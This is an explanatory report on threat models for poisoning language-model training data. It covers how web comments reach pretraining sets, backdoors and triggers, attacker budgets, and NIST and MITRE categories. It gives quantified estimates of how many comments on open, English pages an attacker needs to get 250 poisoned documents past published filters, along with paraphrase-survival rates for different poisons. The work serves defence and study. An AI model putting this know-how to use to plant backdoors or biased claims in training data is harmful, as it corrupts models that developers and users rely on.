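# Who can change the training data: threat models for attacks on machine learning during training

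## How training data is collected and what a training-time attack does

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output (billions of them in a large language model), until the output fits the examples. In a training-time attack, someone alters the examples to change the model's behaviour, which they can do without touching the program or the computers it runs on. A threat model is a written statement of who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they know, how much they can change and what they want. Writing one requires knowing how the examples are collected.

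### One comment on its way into a language model

Most developers publish little about their data. An exception is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that released its Olmo 3 family of language models along with their data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step. Suppose that in 2024 a reader posts a comment recommending one brand of tyre under a newspaper article.

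The newspaper decides whether its pages carry comments and who may post them. Common Crawl, which periodically copies much of the public web and gives the copies away, may then fetch the page. The Olmo team started with 104 of these copies, made up to the end of December 2024. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), site owners control whether a stranger can add text, crawl operators and developers control what the crawl captures, and developers control what they keep afterwards. The person who wrote the comment has little or no direct control over any of this.

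According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3's pretraining and all of those in two other open collections, DCLM and FineWeb. Its share of Olmo 3's final mix is lower, roughly three quarters, when measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). Academic PDFs make up 13.6% of the tokens, code from GitHub 6.9%, and Wikipedia with its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. Different outsiders write each of these sources. The Olmo team used a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, so no later edit could have reached the model through that copy.

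Curation then cuts the collection down. A tool strips out menus and similar page elements and keeps the running text, usually with the comments. The Olmo team started from 252.6 billion documents. Rules about length, symbols, repetition, spam and language left 38.8 billion, and removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. Most of these rules apply to whole pages, so whether the tyre comment is kept depends largely on the article above it. A classifier then graded the remaining pages for quality, and the team dropped low-graded pages and repeated high-graded ones. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. A single comment on a high-graded page may therefore appear several times in the training data.

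Only the developer runs these filters, but outsiders can have some effect on what passes them. The quality classifier's examples of good text came partly from ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum, and WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. Developers of open models also publish their filters, and Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker tests a draft on them before posting it.

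In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each next token in the collected text, which is up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. A shorter stage, midtraining, follows on 100 billion tokens that the team chose to improve mathematics, code and question answering. Outsiders get no new chance to change the data during the pretraining run, since anything they contributed is already in the files.

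Fine-tuning shapes how the model responds and uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all the data the Olmo team used after the base model at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining amount. The tyre comment is not used at this stage, but other people's text is. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo recipe, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples. About one in seven comes from WildChat, and another 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers. The preference data, which are judgements of which answer is better, contain about 150,000 pairs, about a fifth of them from WildChat.

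Paid workers are a further group of outsiders at this stage. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that organisations typically get instruction data from crowdsourcing or open-source communities and find this data hard to vet. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) adds external contractors, a group an attacker could join. Because these datasets are small, one bad item makes up a larger share of the data, but a person can realistically read a good part of it.

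Many products then continue to learn from use. QuillBot's *How was your training data acquired* lists user interactions among the writing assistant's data sources, along with open datasets and synthetic data (text generated by other models). Users of such a product send text directly to the developer, so no crawler has to collect it. Spam filters have long worked this way, and the same arrangement exposed Microsoft's chatbot Tay to attack in 2016.

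The large commercial developers report similar stages in less detail. OpenAI's EU AI Act summary for GPT-5.5 lists Common Crawl and third-party public datasets, and mentions quality filtering and deduplication. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's list of sources for Claude 4: public web pages, third parties, labelling services and paid contractors, users who opted in, and data the company generated itself. For the newer Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also names synthetic data from other models, so the developer depends to some degree on whatever shaped those models.

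Anthropic (2026) gives a crawling period for Claude Opus 5 of March 2024 to July 2026. An attacker could have published a page for the crawler to collect at any point in those two-plus years. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside evaluation of Anthropic's summary, found that it describes no individual dataset except Common Crawl. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that most of these routes exist at the big laboratories, but they know very little about how much data comes through each.

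### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or relabelling training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. For example, a contractor could poison a mail filter's training data by deliberately labelling fraudulent emails as harmless. A careless contractor might do the same damage by accident, but that would not be poisoning because it isn't deliberate.

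An untargeted attack makes the model worse in general. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues) describes an attack that made a spam filter useless with access to 1% of its training messages. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour on chosen inputs and is meant to leave its other behaviour unchanged. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of VenoMave, an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system classifies a specific person saying a specific digit.

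A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular input feature, the trigger, is present. Goldblum and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which an image classifier mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs if they had a small yellow sticker, which was the trigger. An attacker plants such a backdoor by adding the sticker to a number of training pictures and giving them all the same wrong label. Nothing else in those pictures supports the label, so the model learns to rely on the sticker. The remaining pictures still have correct labels, so the model handles inputs without a sticker normally, and a developer who tests it on clean pictures won't notice the backdoor.

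*Securing AI Systems* (2025) classes backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, which is reasonable, since the chosen inputs are those that contain the trigger. Backdoors differ in practice because someone has to include the trigger in an input to the finished model. An attacker may do this personally, or may pick a trigger that ordinary users will supply without knowing it, such as the name of a product.

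People who check the data can easily spot wrong labels. Goldblum and colleagues therefore treat clean-label attacks separately. In these attacks, the attacker alters the items themselves, sometimes very slightly, and leaves each with a label that a human checker would accept, so reading through the data is a weaker safeguard.

Goldblum and colleagues also write the attacker's problem as one optimisation inside another. In simplified notation:

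$$\min_{X_p \in C} \; L\big(F(x_t, \theta'),\, y_{adv}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L\big(F(X_p \cup X_c, \theta),\, Y\big)$$

The right-hand part is the developer's ordinary training, which finds the weights θ′ that minimize the model F's error L on the clean data X_c and the poisoned data X_p together, given the labels Y. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the poison so that a model with those weights gives the answer y_adv on the chosen input x_t. Solving this takes a lot of computation, and Goldblum and colleagues note that published attacks of this type implicitly assume the attacker knows the whole training set, which a stranger on the web does not.

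The most important symbol for a threat model is C, the set of changes the attacker can make. For the newspaper's reader, C contains short texts on pages that accept comments. For a labelling contractor, it contains labels on the items in one work queue. For an employee with write access to the stored data, it may contain almost any change to that data.

### Attacks that leave training alone

The distinction between attacking training and attacking the trained model is older than language models. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses the example of an intrusion detection system, software that watches network traffic and classifies it as normal or hostile. The paper calls an attack causative if it alters training through influence over the training data, for example by feeding the detector misleading traffic until it accepts a known exploit. An exploratory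 attack leaves training unchanged and probes the learner, or analyses it offline, to find out what it will let through. An attacker might, for instance, send variants of an exploit until one gets past the detector.

Barreno and colleagues also classified attacks in two other ways. The first is a continuous scale from targeted to indiscriminate. The second separates integrity attacks, which let hostile traffic through, from availability attacks, which cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable and an administrator may switch it off. They also warned that an attacker could gradually shift a system that keeps learning after release, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) used the same distinction between causative and exploratory attacks in its account of poisoning, and *Data Poisoning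 in Deep Learning* (2025) credits Barreno and colleagues with introducing poisoning attacks.

Attacks on a finished model are now mostly called evasion. The attacker modifies a particular input so that the model gives a wrong answer, without changing the weights. A backdoor can look similar from outside, because a modified input also produces a wrong answer, but the attacker creates the weakness during training and the same trigger works on many inputs.

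Text that a model reads while answering is harder to distinguish from training data, since the same web page can serve as both. Many assistants search the web or a company's documents and pass what they find to the model along with the user's question, a technique called retrieval. If the tyre comment turns up in such a search, it may sway that answer, but the effect ends once the comment is gone from the site and the search index. If the comment was in the pretraining data, deleting it from the newspaper's site does not change the model, and Graf and colleagues point out that fixing the model may require retraining it from scratch.

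Definitions of poisoning differ. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an attack during the training and fine-tuning phases. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) also defines it as an attack on training, but elsewhere extends the term to attacks on the repositories from which a deployed system retrieves data. The usual reference is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), but papers interpret it differently. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) takes its definition of poisoning to cover "training or inference data". *SoK* (2026), a study of prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input), lists an attacker's control of training data and control of resources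 that a model reads as separate categories in the taxonomy.

For choosing controls, it is more useful to count planted text as poisoning only if it changed the model's weights. Retrieving the tyre comment does not change the weights, but the comment becomes training data if the developer later trains on that conversation.

An attacker can also change a model's weights directly. Hershkovitz calls this model poisoning, and his examples include tampering with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights that others download and build on. Model poisoning can also happen in federated learning, where many devices train on their own data and send only updates to a central server, because a participant can falsify the update itself. Vassilev's slides on the taxonomy list control over the training set and control over the model as separate capabilities. A threat model needs to list them separately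 too, because clean training data doesn't protect against a tampered checkpoint.

### Strangers' data, by invitation

Ordinary computer security uses firewalls, passwords and access rights to keep strangers out. Goldblum and colleagues point out that dataset creators often "invite the outside world in" by harvesting data from anonymous and unverified sources. The newspaper's reader was allowed to comment, and the crawler copied the page as it copies any other, so no log records an intrusion. The page doesn't show whether the comment was part of an attack, because that depends on why the reader wrote it and perhaps on how many similar comments the same person posted elsewhere.

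A system that needs so much data can seldom refuse outside data. Barreno and colleagues describe a trade-off in which relying more on prior knowledge reduces an attacker's influence on a learner but also reduces the influence of legitimate data. The size of a web corpus also reduces the danger less than one might expect. Graf and colleagues report that in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

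Goldblum and colleagues divide outsiders' opportunities into passive and active manipulation. A passive attacker places data where a collector may find it. This requires no contact with the developer, but the attacker cannot know which pages will end up in the training set. An active attacker sends data directly to the collector, for instance through a chatbot or a spam filter that learns from its users. This attacker has a much better idea of where the data will go, but usually leaves an account or address that the developer can check, limit or block.

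Some routes only partly fit this division. A person who contributes to an open dataset is active towards its maintainer but passive towards every developer who later downloads it. Insiders, meaning people or automated agents with authorised access, do not need to get past a collector.

| Entry route | Who can use it | What they can change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pages, comments and code | Anyone who can publish or post | Text and code that a crawler may copy | Passive |
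| Datasets that list web addresses | The new owner of a lapsed domain | What the address returns to later downloaders | Passive |
| Scheduled snapshots | Anyone who can edit the source, such as Wikipedia | The wording at the moment of copying | Passive |
| Open datasets | Contributors, and people who send material to maintainers | Examples and labels | Active towards the maintainer, passive towards developers |
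| Inputs collected from deployed systems | Users of the product | Messages, files, ratings and corrections | Active |
| Insiders | Employees, contractors and AI agents with authorised access | Data, labels, and sometimes the filters | Neither |

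## Describing the attacker: access, knowledge, budget and aim

A threat model should identify how strangers can reach a training set, such as through a comment box or a feedback button. The developer also needs to write down how much each of these people could change, what they know and what they want, in a form that a colleague can check. "An attacker poisons 1% of the data" is hard to check because it doesn't specify a person or a system. A colleague could use the access settings to check a more specific claim, such as "A labelling contractor can change any label in one queue of 5,000 items until the batch closes."

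### The fields of a threat model

The description of the entry route should name a system and a permission, such as "can post comments on this site" or "can write to this storage folder". It should also cover people who use someone else's access. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, warns that stolen credentials may give an attacker write access to data and models used in development. An outsider can gain an employee's access this way.

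The second field lists the operations the attacker can perform: adding, altering, relabelling, deleting or reordering items. Most outsiders can only add items. The owner of a web page can also alter or delete it before a crawler arrives, and a labelling contractor can relabel items. Reordering normally takes access to the pipeline, though not necessarily to the data. Training programs commonly shuffle the data using a random number generator, and Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for the US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives that generator as an example of code an attacker might modify.

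The next field records the training stage that the poisoned items reach and any training that follows it. Later training on clean data may weaken the effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, further clean training slowly eroded a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, explains that organisations using third-party models often have little or no view of the original training data. A company in this position should write "unknown" for the earlier stages, because a blank would suggest that nobody could have poisoned them.

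The budget should include both the poison count and the poison rate. In the same poisoning experiments, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Someone who saw only the rates would think one attack was more than twenty times as large as the other. The budget should also include computation, because some attacks need a lot of it. Goldblum and colleagues describe MetaPoison, which designs poisoned images by simulating the victim's training and needs many GPUs to run efficiently.

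A threat model should list the attacker's knowledge of the model, the data and the filters separately, because an attacker can know about one without knowing about the others. The spam-filter attack by Nelson and colleagues shows why knowledge of the data matters. The attacker puts words from legitimate emails into messages that the filter will learn as spam, so that it later blocks legitimate mail. An attacker who has a sample of the victim's email can choose words that the victim's correspondents use, and otherwise has to take words from a dictionary.

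How much the attacker must know about the model depends on the method. Feature-collision attacks alter training images until the network represents them almost the same way as the image the attacker wants misclassified. Goldblum and colleagues report that these attacks were brittle in a benchmark where the attacker did not know the victim's architecture and training settings. MetaPoison, however, succeeded against Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains models for its customers.

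Timing covers when the attacker can first and last act, and whether they can see the result and try again. A web author has to publish before the crawl and may wait a year or more for the resulting model. A user of a product that keeps learning can send data, watch what changes and adjust. A useful description also records the point after which deleting the attacker's data no longer helps.

An attacker may need to stay unnoticed by people who read the data, people who test the model, or both. In the 250-document experiments, the model only had to behave normally without the trigger, and the poisoned documents contained gibberish that any reader would spot. Clean-label attacks are designed to go unnoticed by people who read the data as well. A few attackers don't need to hide. For example, MITRE lists a technique called Erode Dataset Integrity, in which the attacker wants people to lose trust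 in a dataset and waste effort correcting it.

The last field, the aim, should specify which behaviour the attacker wants, on which inputs and how often. "Damage the model" is too vague to test. The aim can also be to protect one's own privacy. Goldblum and colleagues include tools such as Fawkes, which people use to alter photographs of themselves so that face-recognition systems can't learn to identify them. Later work found Fawkes ineffective against real-world systems.

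### The threat model as a formula

The formula for a targeted attack that Goldblum and colleagues give covers other aims too if a general attacker's loss replaces the error on one chosen input:

$$\min_{X_p \in C} \; L_{adv}(\theta') \quad \text{where} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{train}(X_p \cup X_c,\, \theta)$$

As before, θ′ is the weights produced by training on the clean data X_c and the poison X_p together, although real training only approximately minimizes its error, L_train. L_adv is a number that is low when the attacker gets what they want. C is the set of all poisoned data that this attacker could get into training.

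L_adv represents the attacker's aim. For an untargeted attack, it is the negative of the model's average error on ordinary inputs, so minimizing it maximizes the error. For a backdoor, it measures how far the model's output is from the one the attacker wants on inputs with the trigger, plus a penalty for any change on inputs without it. C covers the attacker's route, permitted operations, budget and deadline. How well the attacker can search C depends on what they know, because someone who doesn't know the clean data or the training settings can't calculate θ′ and has to guess.

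A web author controls the poison X_p only through the set of pages S they choose. Crawling and filtering turn these pages into X_p = g(S), where g stands for everything the pipeline does to them. If an attacker instead edits the files after filtering, g leaves the poison unchanged.

Let C_web be everything that a web author could get into the final dataset, and C_edit everything that a person with write access could put there. The editor could insert any text that the web author could, so C_web lies inside C_edit, and therefore:

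$$\min_{X_p \in C_{web}} L_{adv}(\theta') \;\ge\; \min_{X_p \in C_{edit}} L_{adv}(\theta')$$

The web author can do at most as well as the editor, but the inequality does not show how much worse they might do. Any attack in the smaller set, C_web, is also available to the editor, but proving that an attack works for C_edit does not establish that anyone could carry it out from the web. Safety guarantees carry over in the opposite direction, because a proof that nothing in C_edit can do harm would also cover C_web.

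Defenders rarely have such a proof. A failed attack does not provide one, because most attack methods for neural networks only approximate the best possible poison. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the formal security proofs available for some cryptography.

### One backdoor, two attackers

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* assumes an attacker who can change a fixed number of training examples in any way. In the main experiment, the researchers scattered poisoned documents at random through the training data to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, this backdoor worked in every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their attacks with 100 documents failed.

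The assumption fits an employee who can edit the filtered dataset. It fits a person who can only post web pages much less well.

| Field | Can edit the filtered dataset | Can only post web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Entry route | Write access to stored training files | Public pages that a crawler may copy |
| Operations | Add, alter, relabel, delete, perhaps reorder | Add; alter or delete their own pages before the crawl |
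| Stage reached | Any stage whose files they can edit | Mainly pretraining |
| Budget | 250 insertions | Enough pages for 250 to survive curation |
| Knowledge | The data, the filters and perhaps the training settings | Whatever the developer has published |
| Timing | Until the run reads the files | Before the crawl |
| Who might notice | Colleagues, access logs, file checks | Readers of the pages, filters |
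| Aim | Gibberish after the trigger | Gibberish after the trigger |

If 250 of these documents are in the training data, a model of the tested kind will probably learn the backdoor, whichever of the two people wrote them. The backdoor is equally hard to find by testing in both cases, and write access to the training data does not help an attacker get the trigger into an input later.

The attack takes more work for the web author than for the employee. The employee only has to insert 250 documents, while the web author needs 250 to remain after a crawler and several filters have discarded most of what they see. Olmo 3's curation kept about 4% of the documents it started with. At that rate the web author would need about 6,500 pages, and might need considerably more because the poison contains long runs of gibberish, which quality filters are designed to remove. The web author could write more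 natural text to get past the filters, but that would be a different poison, and the figure of 250 would not be evidence of how many documents it requires.

The web author's text is also less likely to have a lasting effect, because it enters during pretraining, before midtraining and fine-tuning. An employee may be able to place poison in one of these later stages, where less clean training follows.

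In another experiment in the paper, the researchers fine-tuned a model on harmful questions. Half contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers, and the other half had no trigger and were paired with refusals. This result doesn't transfer to the web author at all, because the attacker has to write the answers in the fine-tuning data, as a contractor might. A web page with a similar question and answer may end up in the pretraining data, but that is a different attack and would have to be tested separately.

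### Common mistakes

Many threat models assume write access without naming the system the attacker can write to. This is acceptable in a laboratory study of how models learn, but a developer who copies the assumption won't know which system to protect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites earlier work showing that people can change the web data that developers collect for pretraining. It acknowledges that the feasibility of the contractor route into fine-tuning is less well studied. A developer can similarly mark a route as a guess until someone has checked it.

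A second mistake is to assume that the attacker controls a percentage of the data that nobody could supply. Earlier work on pretraining, for example, assumed 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model above, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that the researchers used. For Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, it is about 3.5 million documents. Percentages are less misleading for small datasets. One per cent of a spam filter's 10,000 training messages is 100 emails, which a single sender could manage.

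It is also easy to forget the filters, particularly when the evidence comes from experiments that add poison directly to the finished training files. Assuming that filters will catch everything is just as risky. If an attacker tests drafts on published filters, the filters' false negatives matter more than their average performance.

It is easy to overlook that an attacker who supplies a training example may not control its label. The sender of an email writes the message, but the recipient usually decides whether it is spam. The attack by Nelson and colleagues needs its messages to be labelled "spam", which a recipient would probably do anyway if they were unwanted. An attack that needs a fraudulent message to be labelled "harmless" requires help from somebody who assigns labels. In federated learning, Goldblum and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that an attacker controls the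 data, labels and updates on their own device, though these are only a small part of the total. Pretraining text needs no separate labels, so its author supplies both the input and the output the model is trained to predict.

### The categories in NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS

Two public classifications can save some of the work of filling in the fields. One is the NIST taxonomy, whose current edition, AI 100-2 E2025, dates from March 2025. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, which classify or forecast, it lists six capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, control of test inputs, control of source code, query access to the model, and "label limit", which records whether the attacker controls the labels. The attacker's goal may be to make the system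 unavailable, to make it give the answers the attacker wants, or to extract private information. For generative systems, NIST adds misuse as a goal.

The label category is useful because it requires a threat model to specify whether the attacker controls labels, which many leave out. But "training data control" covers anyone who can insert or modify some of the samples, so a newspaper commenter and a database administrator fall into the same category. The definition doesn't mention deleting or reordering samples, and the list omits how the attacker's data gets in, how many items are involved and the attacker's deadline.

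NIST grades an attacker's knowledge as white-box (full), black-box (little or none) or gray-box (anything between), and calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to ordinary users. This framework suits attacks on a finished model better than poisoning. For example, an attacker who writes web pages may have read every filter the developer published without ever querying the model.

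MITRE is more specific about the routes an attacker can take. Version 2026.07 of ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's immediate purpose, such as gathering information or gaining initial access. It has entries for poisoned datasets that an attacker publishes, interference with outside labelling services, and expired domains in a dataset's list of web addresses. Its main poisoning entry, revised in July 2026, covers adding, removing and modifying samples, altering labels, and manipulating feedback or data collection. The older wording in MITRE's *Poison Training Data* mentioned only changes to the data or its labels.

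ATLAS has no field for budget, training stage or attacker knowledge. Knowledge appears only as something the attacker looks for, for example in a company's technical blogs. Each technique has a maturity grade, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. The lowest grade, Feasible, means the technique has worked in a research setting. The higher grades are Demonstrated and Realized.

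ATLAS grades Training Data Poisoning as Realized, but the entry covers predictive, generative and agentic AI together, so the grade does not mean that anyone has poisoned the pretraining of a large language model. The narrower entries for expired domains and published datasets are graded Demonstrated. A developer can take the attacker's routes and operations from ATLAS, and the goals and the question about labels from NIST. They will have to work out the attacker's budget, timing and knowledge of the filters from their own pipeline.

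## Pages, comments and code posted for crawlers to collect

The weakest attacker in a threat model for training data can only publish a website, comment on someone else's, or share code, and wait for crawlers to collect it. Almost anyone can do this, so even a small chance of success per item matters if posting is easy enough to repeat.

### Pages the attacker owns

An attacker who owns a website controls all of its text, but that text must still pass the filters. Publishing many copies of a page gains little, because deduplication removes them. A crawler also has to find the site. If somebody recognises the site as malicious, a developer can exclude all of it with one entry on a blocklist.

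A cryptocurrency scam suggests that such pages may reach commercial models. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked ChatGPT in November 2024 for a program that buys tokens on a trading platform. The code sent his wallet's private key to an address run by thieves, who emptied the wallet of about $2,500 within 30 minutes. The thieves had posted documentation for their fake service on GitHub (the main site where programmers publish code), Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman. Human programmers read those sites too, so the thieves may not have had AI training in mind.

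Chen and colleagues then tested how common this is. They had language models turn the text of known scam pages into more than 265,000 ordinary-looking programming requests, and gave these to four models released in 2024. On average, 4.24% of the resulping programs contained a malicious address. The researchers then gave 1,377 requests on which all four models had failed to seven models from 2025, which produced malicious addresses for 12.9% to 47.3% of them. The researchers point out that this test was deliberately hard, so the higher figures are not estimates of how often ordinary users get such code. Neither is the 4.24%, because every request started from a scam page.

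The researchers conclude that scam pages have contaminated the training data. This is the most likely explanation, but they inferred it from the models' output and did not trace any address to a training document. In 342 of the 1,377 hard requests, the request contained a scam address or domain that a model could have copied. A model might also invent a plausible address that a scammer happens to own. The study therefore doesn't show how many pages a scammer needs to publish.

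### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues put numbers on a different version of this attack, in which software posts comments on many websites that other people run. They compare it to a propaganda campaign by automated social-media accounts, except that the intended readers are crawlers. They estimate the inclusion probability, which is the chance that an item an attacker tries to plant ends up in the final training set, as a product of three factors:

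$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

A page counts as injectable if an outsider can add text to it. "Captured" means the added text remains after a crawler saves the page and a tool reduces it to plain text, and "not filtered" means the page passes curation. Each factor is measured only on pages that passed the earlier steps, so multiplying the factors does not require the steps to be independent.

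For the first factor, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of the pages, to avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the tools the Olmo team used. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

Filtering removed far more pages. Rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the remaining pages, the English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three. The researchers also tried removing duplicate documents, but this did not change the survival rate.

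The content of a comment made little difference to these whole-page filters. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers had GPT-4.1 reword comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not significantly improve. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. An attacker who can run the published filters therefore gains more by choosing pages that pass than by rewording comments.

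### How many comments 250 documents would take

Multiplying the three factors gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which does not match these factors. In earlier experiments, 250 poisoned documents in the training set were enough for a backdoor. Getting that many in would take about 250 / 0.00134 ≈ 186,000 attempts on random pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated commenting.

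The figure of 186,000 pages makes the attack look harder than it is. The 3.4% factor counts every page without comments as a failed attempt, but a program can skip those pages and post only on the 6,300 or so that have comments. On a page with comments, the chance of success is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, which is about thirty times the headline estimate. The 4% figure is better for estimating exposure, because posting is the part that takes effort and that a website might notice.

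An attacker can improve the odds further by commenting only on English pages, since the English filter removes the rest. If English pages pass the other filters about as often as pages in other languages, the chance per comment rises to roughly 10%. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers may find it easier to saturate languages with less text on the web.

Many of the 3.4% of pages on which the researchers detected comments would not accept one from a stranger, which makes the attack harder. In a separate count in the appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with a comment platform (23%) had a form that anyone could use without creating an account. The table combines this share with the other estimates, assuming that pages with open forms pass the filters as often as other pages with comments.

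| Pages the attacker visits | Chance per page | Pages visited for 250 documents | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 0.13% | 186,000 | 6,300 |
| Random pages, posting only where no account is needed | 0.03% | 820,000 | 6,300 |
| Pages with comments | 4% | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| English pages with comments (rough estimate) | 10% | 2,600 | 2,600 |

All four rows assume that the site publishes the comment and leaves it up. The researchers posted test comments without an account on their own installation of WordPress, the most common comment platform, using its default settings. But a real site may have a spam filter or a moderator, and neither is visible in a saved page. The sample also contained only pages that Common Crawl had already collected, but a real attacker would have to guess which pages the next crawl will include.

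Graf and colleagues used filters from a single open pipeline. They could not examine the crawlers and filters that large laboratories run, so the chance of inclusion there could be higher or lower. The formula is more useful to a laboratory than the 0.13% figure, because its staff can plant marked text in stored pages and measure each factor on their own pipeline.

Graf and colleagues also compare their 0.13% of Common Crawl with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3. The comparison makes the threat sound greater than it is, because an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to poison 0.13% of it. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, since one is a share of crawled pages and the other is a share of a finished dataset.

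### Why adverts don't work

Anyone with money can put text on other people's pages by buying advertising space through an automated exchange, but Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. A visitor's browser normally fills these by running a script that starts an auction and loads the winning advert, but Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts.

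A crawler that runs scripts collects little more advertising text. When the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser, 76% of the slots filled with a frame from another site, and browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but none of that text came from an advertiser. Two thirds of it was topic links that Google shows when it has no advert for a slot, and the rest was stray program code.

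The second factor in the formula is therefore practically zero for these automated adverts. The researchers left out sponsored articles and other adverts that a publisher places directly, because the publisher chooses or approves them. Such text can be part of the ordinary page, so this result doesn't justify excluding it from a threat model. However, it would be hard to buy on thousands of sites.

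### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned text. They planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What had to survive | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
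| Repetition of the user's instructions after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting is thus a strong defence against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters. The figure of 250 documents comes from a gibberish backdoor, and at a survival rate of 1.2% an attacker would need about 80 times as many documents to get 250 through. Rewriting protects much less against planted opinions or false facts, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning and so plain claims in ordinary language mostly survive.

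### The effect on trained models

Graf and colleagues then trained models on claims about brands, the kind of poison that survives best. For each of three pairs (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured one brand. They mixed 40 of these into the training data and kept 20 for testing. The test checked whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's brand or to the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model would give the attacker's version the higher probability about half the time.

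The researchers pretrained models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with poison making up 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of conversation and safe behaviour. The table shows the change in the attacker's favour, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Model size | After pretraining, 0.001% poison | After pretraining, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
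|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the poison clearly worked at every size. Afterwards, at the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. With only 20 test questions per pair of brands, a change of two or three points is hard to tell from noise. The trend is reassuring, but 1.3 billion parameters is small for a current model, and we can't predict from this table what would happen at a hundred times that size.

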